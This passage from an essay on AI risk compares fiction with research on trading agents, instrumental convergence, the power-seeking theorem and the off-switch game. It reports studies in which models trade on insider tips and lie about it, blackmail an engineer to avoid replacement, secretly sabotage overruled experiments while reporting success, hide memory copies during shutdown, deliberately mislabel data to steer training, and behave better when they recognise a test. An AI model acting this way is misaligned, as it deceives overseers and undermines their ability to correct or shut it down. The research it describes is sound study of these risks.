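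The Bank has sounded more worried in later statements, though not mainly about trading. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She thought agents could make a crisis worse if they all reacted to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drifted away from the original ones. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) concentrates instead on the danger that the newest models will help criminals break into financial firms faster than the firms can repair their software. By November the Committee thought that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both singly and in groups (Bank of England, 2026, *Financial Stability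 Report*). That month Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Committee, thought trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. Hall had been warning about AI traders since at least 2024.

The Committee worries at least as much about a crash that would not serve any program's objective. If many firms use the same model or data, they may hold the same investments and sell them at the same time. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, each will sell if its price falls by 3%, and each sale pushes the price down by 1%. If three funds sell for unrelated reasons, the other seven sell too, and the price falls by about 10%. Every program has followed a sensible rule for limiting its own losses. When the International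 Monetary Fund asked people in the industry what could go wrong if generative AI spread through the markets, the most common answer was this kind of herding, together with a market dominated by a few firms.

Central banks have started to test for it. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank to put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), describes simulations intended to find the conditions under which AI traders herd. She adds that the work could explore how to make the agents' objectives take account of public policy. That would put some of the missing 10,000 back into the sum, although somebody would have to decide how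 much and express it in a form that a program could measure.

### The flash crash

The steepest phase of the real crash of 6 May 2010 began with a program much simpler than VIXAL. According to a joint report that September by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large mutual fund group started selling futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index at 2.32 pm New York time. It planned to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The group set its selling program to target 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

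High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first, then began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The fall spread to ordinary shares. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, and a few shares sold for a cent. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds.

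The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This was a bad proxy, because volume rose as traders passed the same contracts around. But the program was not an optimising agent, since it followed one fixed rule and never compared possible actions. The crash also did not help its owner, who was selling as prices fell.

The high-frequency programs are harder to classify, because their owners did design them to make money. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of every trade in these futures that day and on the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The pattern should have changed if their programs had identified the crash as an opportunity and traded to make it worse. These traders may still have amplified the fall by trading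 as usual.

The closest match to VIXAL that day was Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in west London. He used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect the price to fall. This is called spoofing, and he pleaded guilty to it in 2016. According to the American authorities, he made about $879,000 on the day of the crash. Sarao had an incentive and the means to push prices down, but he had the idea himself and his software only carried it out. It is also doubtful that he had much to do with the crash. He switched the software off shortly before the steepest fall, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who later reconstructed the day's trading, thought it very unlikely that his orders were the cause.

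### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that an error in installing software had caused the loss, although from outside it looked as though a trading program had gone rogue.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused an old software switch, and on the eighth server that switch still activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the total was complete. But Knight had moved the code that kept count years earlier, so the eighth server continued sending small orders after customers' orders had been filled. That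 morning, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Suspecting the new code, Knight's staff then removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had treated them as warnings.

This case didn't involve an optimiser or a misspecified objective either. Like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the router had no instruction to stop. An agent optimising for profit would have stopped within seconds, because Power Peg was losing money on nearly every trade.

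These two disasters are still relevant to the novel because they show how much damage a program can do before anyone understands what is happening. Hoffmann's fund manages $10 billion, and a sale of $4.1 billion was enough to help start a real crash. Neither disaster involved a program that had learned to profit from the damage. The best evidence about such programs comes from simulated markets.

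### Trading programs that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which learning programs traded. Each program received private information about an asset's true value and chose how much to buy or sell. Other simulated investors traded partly at random, and a market maker, which stands ready to trade with everyone, set the price. The programs learned by a standard method called Q-learning. Each program kept an estimate of the profit from each order size in each situation. It usually picked the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated its estimates from the results.

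If the programs compete, each trades aggressively on its information. Their orders quickly push the price towards the asset's real value, and little profit remains. If they all trade less aggressively, the price moves less and they all earn more. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively and made larger profits than competition would have allowed. This made prices less informative, which is bad for everyone who relies on them.

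The researchers found that this can happen in two ways. Where there is little random trading, the programs can learn to hold back as long as the price moves as expected. When it moves too far, which suggests that somebody has traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and lose their extra profits. The threat of losing those profits deters each program from trading aggressively in the first place.

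Where there is a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy to work as an alarm, but the programs can still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a bold order gains 12 or loses 8 with equal probability, so that it earns 2 on average, and a cautious order always earns 1. A program that loses 8 on its first few bold orders will rate them too low and rarely try them again, so it never corrects the estimate. Good luck does not cause the same problem, because the program keeps placing an order it overrates and soon corrects the estimate. If every program has this bias, they all become too cautious, and together they make more money than they would by competing well. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

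The experiment supports an important part of the Bank's warning, that programs scored only on their own profit can discover a harmful strategy by themselves. The artificial stupidity result shows that they do not need to be clever to do so. But the experiment concerns collusion, not crashes. Its market is also far simpler than a real one, and a Q-learning program needs an enormous number of practice rounds, which would be expensive with real money.

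Language models may come to collude in a different way, because the text they are trained on already describes collusion. Neves and Bussmann (2026), who work at Brazil's competition authority, let language-model agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The results differed between English and Portuguese, and agents that could communicate with each other began to imitate the concerns people might express about collusion. The study covers shop prices, not shares, but it suggests that a regulator who tests an agent in one language may learn little about how it behaves in another.

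Some contrary evidence comes from simulated share markets, where language models told to follow a particular trading style have tended to keep to it even when it lost money. An agent like that is less of a profit maximiser than VIXAL, and the person who writes its instructions has more influence over what it does.

### The insider-trading test

In late 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tested whether a language model would break the law under pressure. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* describes the experiment. In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the most capable models, played a trading agent at an invented company. It could read messages, look up market information and buy or sell shares.

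The researchers put the model under pressure in three ways: its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, its own search for good trades failed, and a colleague predicted a poor quarter. Then another employee passed on the secret that two companies were about to announce a merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on secrets like this one. In about three-quarters of the runs, it bought the shares anyway. When reporting to its manager, it usually hid the real reason and gave an innocent one, such as market trends.

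Less pressure made the model less likely to trade on the tip. Telling it plainly not to trade on inside information also helped, but it still sometimes did. METR later found something similar when it asked o3 not to cheat.

The test became well known after the British government's AI Safety Summit featured it in November 2023, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, they used one main scenario, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Also, nobody had trained GPT-4 to maximise a portfolio's returns, so its behaviour probably came from playing a trader under pressure, a role it could have learned from many real and fictional examples.

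*Chat Bankman-Fried*, named after the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later built on the idea by asking a range of language models to play the chief executive of a financial firm, who could misuse customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed greatly in how often they did so. When the researchers changed the expected profit, the attitude to risk or the regulation, the models responded roughly as economic theory predicts for people, but their responses to changes in how the company was governed did not fit the theory. For regulators, this suggests that some deterrents that work on human executives may also work on a model playing one, though others may not.

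Researchers have also used Apollo's scenario to test lie detectors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple program to recognise deception from a language model's internal activity. They tested it on several kinds of deceptive answer, including false explanations for insider trades. Set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers, but the researchers did not consider it good enough to rely on. At that setting, a bank that checked a million honest messages a day would get about 10,000 false alarms.

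### How accurate is the novel?

The mechanism is real. VIXAL's crash follows from an objective that rewards the fund's gains and ignores everybody else's losses.

Much of the rest of the plot does not follow from VIXAL's objective. Bichler and Nitzan write that VIXAL has become self-aware, but their explanation of the crash doesn't rely on this. The violence is even harder to explain. The intruder arrives before Hoffmann suspects anything, and the break-in starts the investigation that exposes VIXAL. VIXAL might have a reason to act against Hoffmann later, once he tries to stop it, because staying switched on helps a program make money. Before then, a program pursuing only profit would have left him alone, but Harris needs the break-in for suspense.

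VIXAL's escape is also too easy. Besides a computer to run on, a trading program needs a brokerage account holding money as security for its bets. If VIXAL copied itself on to a stranger's laptop, it could not trade from there until it had opened or stolen an account, and a broker could then close that account. Hoffmann sets fire to the hardware, but he could have telephoned the fund's brokers and asked them to stop accepting its orders. They might have hesitated, but a client's enormous unhedged bet would have given their risk departments reason to worry.

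The novel's main weakness is its treatment of prevention. The fund's risk officer objects to the missing hedges and later dies in a fall down a lift shaft, after which almost nothing restrains VIXAL's trading. In the real crash, a five-second pause in trading helped to stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. American regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and revised the rules that halt the whole stock market after a fall of 7%. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020.

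Pauses like these can also weaken the incentive to make a crash more likely. Suppose a halt gives buyers time to return, so that the short position gains only 20 in a crash instead of 100. The position then loses about 0.3 on average, and paying to make a crash more likely increases the loss to about 0.5, so VIXAL would do better to keep its hedges. The calculation changes if the fall resumes after the halt, and some markets have no halts. Adrian (2026) warned at the European Central Bank's forum that fast automated trading may spread to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. Breeden has raised the idea of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

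### Perhaps VIXAL is only a hedge fund

Bichler and Nitzan would object to much of this, because it treats VIXAL as a malfunctioning machine and they think it works correctly. They are political economists who see capitalism as a system of power, in which owners try to increase their wealth faster than everyone else's. Fear is useful to owners because it makes most investors move as a herd, and anyone who can predict the herd can take its money. VIXAL does this better than a person could because it never panics. They call its intelligence "anything but autonomous", since its goal is the one owners already had.

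This reading is persuasive. A human trader would calculate the profit on the short position in the same way, and Sarao knew without an AI that falling prices can be profitable. The reading also limits what alignment would achieve, because making the program perfectly obedient will not protect anybody else if its objective is the same as its owner's. The Financial Policy Committee made a milder version of this point when it noted that firms' private incentives can fail to reflect the harm the firms cause to the market.

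But this reading leaves out that VIXAL breaks its owners' rules. They told it to hedge, and by Bichler and Nitzan's own account it abandoned the hedges because it could pursue its goal better without them. When Hoffmann finds out, he tries to destroy it and does himself great harm in the process. A human fund manager who thought of causing a crash would also have to think about prison, colleagues who might talk, and perhaps conscience. VIXAL's objective includes none of these, so it operates without most of the restraints on an ordinary hedge fund.

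The law tries to hold people responsible for their trading programs. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would have to answer for what their AI systems did. That gives them a reason to test a program carefully before they let it trade. Convicting anyone of manipulation may be harder, because American law generally requires proof of intent. If a program learned by trial and error that crashes are profitable, and its owners never knew, prosecutors might find that nobody intended to manipulate the market.

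## Machines that resist being switched off and deceive their makers

Most rogue machines in fiction resist their makers' attempts to switch them off, and many lie to their makers first. VIXAL-4, for example, survives Hoffmann's attempt to burn it because it has already copied itself elsewhere. A machine could resist for three quite different reasons.

A machine may resist being switched off because it fears death. Most film machines seem to, and HAL tells the astronaut who is disconnecting it that it is afraid. Animals fear death because those that didn't left fewer offspring. Machines didn't evolve this way, so a machine would have to acquire the fear by some other route, perhaps by learning to imitate people.

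A machine may resist being switched off because somebody told it to survive. In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a program called ELOPe rewrites emails to make them more persuasive. When the company is about to cancel the project, its designer secretly instructs the program to win support for the project. ELOPe starts sending and altering emails on its own, and uses them to obtain servers, reassign staff and eventually arm itself. The designer's instruction comes close to making survival the objective, since a cancelled project has no support.

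A machine may also resist being switched off because it has a task that it can't finish once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This is the technical argument, and it doesn't assume that the machine feels fear or has been instructed to survive.

One way to tell these machines apart is to offer a replacement that will do the job equally well. A machine that fears death would still have a reason to object to being switched off, but one that cares only about fetching the coffee would not. Whether ELOPe would object depends on whether its instruction covers the project or that particular copy of the program.

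### HAL's conflicting orders

HAL is hard to classify because it has two of these reasons, a fear of death and an unfinished mission. In Kubrick's film it reports a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to work perfectly. The astronauts Bowman and Poole then discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips and kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, for reasons the film never fully explains.

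Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and the novel alongside it, explained HAL's behaviour. HAL is built to process information accurately and conceal nothing, but the mission's planners order it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. This conflict causes HAL to make mistakes, which lead the astronauts to consider disconnecting it. HAL has never slept, so it fears disconnection as death. It decides to protect itself and then to continue the mission alone, as its emergency orders require.

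The plot works without HAL's fear. Suppose HAL's objective deducts a point whenever it deceives the crew and a point whenever it reveals the secret. HAL then loses points either way while the astronauts are awake and asking questions. Killing them ends the questions, so it scores best unless the objective gives heavy weight to their lives. This is objective misspecification, and the planners could have fixed it by telling the crew the truth. The 1984 film of Clarke's sequel, *2010*, supports this reading. HAL's designer tells it honestly that its ship will probably be destroyed, and HAL carries on with its work.

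### From a task to a reason to stay on

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the technical argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's thesis, called *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental ones. His list contains survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For survival the argument has four premises:

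1. The agent chooses actions by how far they advance its goal.
2. It can advance that goal further if it stays on.
3. It can predict that somebody may switch it off, and it has some way to prevent this.
4. Prevention costs less, measured by the agent's own objective, than it gains.

If all four are true, the agent prevents the shutdown. For example, suppose a robot delivers coffee 95% of the time if people leave it alone, but there is a 10% chance that its owner switches it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Blocking the switch raises that to 95%, so the robot will block it unless the drawbacks of doing so outweigh 9.5% of the value of a coffee. If a second, equally good robot would take over after a shutdown, the chance of delivery is 95% either way, so blocking the switch gains nothing.

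Some of the premises are weaker than others. Hägele and colleagues found that language models often fail inconsistently, which counts against the first premise, at least for hard tasks. The third depends on what people have connected the agent to. Designers have most control over the fourth, because they can make interference difficult or penalise it in the objective.

### The power-seeking theorem

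Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it for each state *s* that an agent could be in:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state, and *V**(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The average, E, runs over many possible reward functions because the formula measures how useful the state would be for goals in general. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit.

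Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

A machine that can either stay off forever or stay on and settle in one of three rooms has four possible outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six. If the machine maximises long-run reward, staying on is therefore best in the other 18. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their conditions, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards, and usually for more. In their Pac-Man example, staying alive suits most reward functions,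 even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The proof doesn't refer to instincts, so it counters the claim that only anthropomorphism could make anyone expect a machine to avoid shutdown. But it makes the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally in a finite world it can fully observe, and that it can't leave the shutdown state. "Most" means most arrangements of the rewards, with each arrangement counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that real designers try to choose good rewards, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. The part that resembles a film, in which agents gather resources at everybody else's expense, is only a conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the mathematics to agents that fall slightly short of optimal.

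### Would an agent really pursue power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that writers on the subject fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and, most strongly, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wiping out all their competitors.

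Thorstad's objection to the theorem is more technical. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the three rooms remain, Dreamland contains the best outcome in 97% of arrangements. By the same counting argument, most machines should now enter Dreamland. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever machine would instead recognise that the Dreamland states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its preferences, and the original result about shutdown is undermined too.

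Also, the count is of shuffled versions of an agent's rewards, but a real agent has only one version. The shuffled versions are informative only if training could easily have produced them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to Bostrom than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random, and asks what she would probably choose. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would end her life. Across all decisions, he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. Staying alive may even leave more to chance, since a powerful new agent makes the future harder to predict. And if Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible,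 gathering resources would slow her down.

Gallow's results differ from the theorem partly because Sia can care about what she does along the way as well as the final outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting the calculation to conquer the world. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute another item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can be perfectly rational in pursuing its goals without being required to preserve them.

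In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to earlier sceptics that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it may predict little because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The comparison with bank robbers and countries is also weaker for such an agent, because robbers have always had to worry about police, and countries about their neighbours.

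These objections count against some stories more than others. *Colossus* depends on a machine that wants power over everybody, but HAL only has to prefer finishing its mission to being disconnected, and a much weaker form of instrumental convergence is enough for that.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes in the classic examples. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everybody tumours for research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because in METR's tests o3 also gave the right answer when asked about cheating and cheated anyway.

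### The off-switch game

If a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, perhaps the machine should be less sure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a simple model in which a robot wants whatever its owner wants but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner can allow the action or switch the robot off.

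Suppose that the robot assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth +10 to the owner and a 20% chance to it being worth −20, and that the owner knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | +10 | 0 | **8** |

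Letting the owner decide is worth 4 more on average than acting, because it avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 20. This gives the robot a selfless reason to leave its off switch alone. If the owner presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was a bad idea.

The result depends on the owner's choices carrying information. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2, half the value of acting, so the robot would do better to bypass her. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability *e* for either kind of action, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which beats acting as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

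As the robot becomes more confident that an action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes from its owner. If it is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7, and deferring to an owner who never errs raises that only to 9.9. The robot therefore does better by acting on its own if its owner is wrong more than about 2% of the time. If it is completely certain, even a perfect owner adds nothing, and any chance that she will press the switch wrongly is a reason to disable the switch.

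HAL is certain of its own judgement. It calls its series "foolproof and incapable of error", and when its diagnosis proves wrong, it blames human error. A machine this certain has no reason to let humans switch it off, however kindly it feels towards the crew.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. Designers also can't make a robot as uncertain as possible about its owner's wishes, because it would be useless. In this model, the robot learns about those wishes only from the owner's decision. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the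 robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes.

The largest assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot's objective is to satisfy its owner's preferences. An agent scored on the number of bugs in a program might infer that its owner is unhappy when she reaches for the off switch, but its score doesn't depend on her happiness. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained language model is uncertain about its owner's preferences in the way the game requires.

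### Deception without feelings

A machine that cannot block its off switch might still persuade people not to press it, perhaps by deceiving them. Here, a system *deceives* somebody when it causes a false belief because that belief leads to actions that serve the system's goal. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is only mistaken, and would give the same date to anyone. This definition suggests an experiment. If researchers change the situation so that the false belief no longer serves the system's goal, a deceptive system should stop causing it.

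This definition fits Ava in *Ex Machina*. She acts as though she is falling in love with Caleb, the programmer judging whether she is conscious. During power cuts that she causes, she tells him not to trust Nathan, who built her. Nathan intends to wipe her memory before building the next model, so she has a reason to escape soon. He later explains that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. She succeeds and leaves Caleb locked in the house. The audience never learns whether she felt anything for him, and her plan works equally well either way.

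*Ex Machina* is an unusually good story about testing. Nathan's test uses Caleb's opinion as a proxy for consciousness, and Ava learns to influence that opinion. Nathan makes the test less reliable by choosing a lonely examiner and basing Ava's face on Caleb's taste in pornography. Caleb can also reprogram the locks. Ava's escape plan would have failed with an independent examiner who had no access to them.

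*Person of Interest* deals with the same problem from the builder's side. In flashbacks in the fourth-season episode "Prophets", the programmer Harold Finch is training early versions of the Machine, his surveillance system. One changes its own code and lies about it, and a later one tries to kill him. Finch destroys the failures and starts again. He eventually makes the finished Machine delete its memories every night, but the second-season episode "Zero Day" reveals that it has been paying people to type them back in. Keeping its memories is an instrumental goal, because a system that has to predict crimes does it better if it can remember the previous day. Finch discards the versions he catches lying, but this method keeps any version that lies well enough to escape notice, and real developers have the same problem.

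### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario, which Anthropic had first used on its own Claude Opus 4. The model worked as an agent at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. It learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

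Most of the models chose blackmail most of the time:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme version, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models cancelled the alert in at least some runs when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

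The researchers also acknowledged that the blackmail test was artificial. They had deliberately limited the options so that the model had to choose between failure and harm, and they noted that a real workplace would offer alternatives, such as raising an objection. The 96% rate therefore applies to one scenario designed to elicit blackmail, and doesn't mean that 96% of agents facing replacement would blackmail somebody. But the test did reveal behaviour that developers could not have inferred from how the models usually act, and the behaviour appeared in models from competing companies with different training.

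Anthropic later reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its models.

### The follow-up of summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They wrote fictional workplace scenarios, had an AI auditor play the other characters, and read the transcripts. When they found a worrying case, they generally ran the same scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models and had another model classify the results.

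In one scenario the model was a research agent at an AI company. It objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent to training, and its superiors overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly, for example by arranging for the experiment to have no effect and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, but told the team.

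A shutdown scenario came closer to the films. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, the model wrote in its reasoning, "I can't risk being deleted". After the operator asked it to remove a public copy of its memory files, it kept a secret one. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, so the case shows only that it can happen.

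Another scenario shows the danger of building machines that never resist anyone. A company founder asked an agent to help him hide from investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. GPT-5.5 tampered in 13 runs, but in some runs it did the opposite and used the founder's own laptop to warn his victims without permission. Lynch and colleagues would have preferred it to refuse and do nothing more, since a model that suspects fraud may be wrong.

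In the most careful experiment, a model read transcripts in which another model had refused on moral grounds to follow an instruction, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. It had to label each transcript to show whether the other model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers changed only what would happen to the labels.

When the prompt said that a correct label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt attached that consequence to the wrong label instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The false answers mostly disappeared when they no longer served a purpose, as the definition of deception predicts.

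Clearer instructions reduced the problem. Mythos Preview's rate fell to 6.7%, though it then often declined to give any label. When the researchers kept the original instructions but added an explicit option to decline, most Claude models usually declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 26.7% of attempts. Models from other companies were much less affected. This does not show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals by a Claude model on subjects Claude models tend to care about.

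The same caution applies to the whole study. The team searched for failures and adjusted some scenarios to particular models, so a model's low failure rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario in which it would fail. Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models.

### Models that recognise a test

Many fictional machines behave well only while someone is testing them. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, and it makes test results harder to interpret.

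In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a way of training models not to break rules covertly. Across a wide range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. When the researchers varied how strongly this idea figured in the reasoning, models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test than when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

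Lynch and colleagues mention another experiment, which suppressed the internal activity that represents this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate on the original test rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, so the improvement since then seems to be more than acting, but the 0% score understated the model's tendency to blackmail.

Awareness of being tested could also push results the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for a game may do things it would not do to a real person. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more than any other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to mean much. It may also have recognised the test in some of the other eight runs without writing about it.

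Better simulations would help, but they become harder to build as models improve at spotting unrealistic details. Records of real use avoid this problem, though the worst behaviour is hopefully rare in them. One incident outside the laboratory resembles these tests. A volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

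### Behaviour and motive

The blackmail tests show that a model can read in a company's emails that it will be replaced, then devise and carry out a harmful plan to prevent it. That is reason enough to deny such a model unsupervised access to the emails, whatever caused the behaviour.

The reasons are much less clear. Survival might be one of the model's goals, as it is for HAL in Clarke's novel. The model might be trying to finish its work, which replacement would prevent. Or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story, in which an AI discovers a guilty secret and uses it. Some researchers think models learned this from fiction. All three explanations would produce the same email to the engineer. The model's written reasoning can help choose between these explanations, but Lynch and colleagues treat it cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action.

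A better method, based on the coffee robot example, is to change one possible motive at a time. Researchers can tell the model that its replacement will pursue exactly the same goal, or they can remove the threat of replacement but keep the conflict over goals. If the model still resorts to blackmail when its successor would do the same work, finishing the work was probably not its motive. The label experiment followed this approach and found that the models changed their answers depending on the consequences. They gave false labels mostly to protect behaviour that they considered morally right, a motive that is rare among film villains, although some of Opus 4.8's reasoning treated the training as a change to itself.

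Developers need to know the motive to choose a remedy. If HAL kills because of conflicting orders, withdrawing the secrecy order is enough. If it is certain of its own judgement, it needs the doubt that the off-switch game describes. If it fears disconnection, both changes may fail. An off switch that HAL can't reach would work in all three cases if the crew knew when to use it.

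## Malice, awakening and the single villain: where the stories mislead

Skynet never appears in *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that it was a national defence computer that came to see all people as a threat and decided on extermination "in a microsecond". In Reese's time the survivors are winning the war, so Skynet has sent a robot into the past to kill their leader's mother before he is born. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet became self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August and fought back when its operators tried to shut it down.

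Screen stories about rogue AI often share five features: hatred of humans, a moment of awakening, a humanlike body, one villain with one plan, and a hero who wins by finding the off switch. Scriptwriters have good reasons to use each one, but the risk from optimising agents hardly depends on any of them.

### Hatred and indifference

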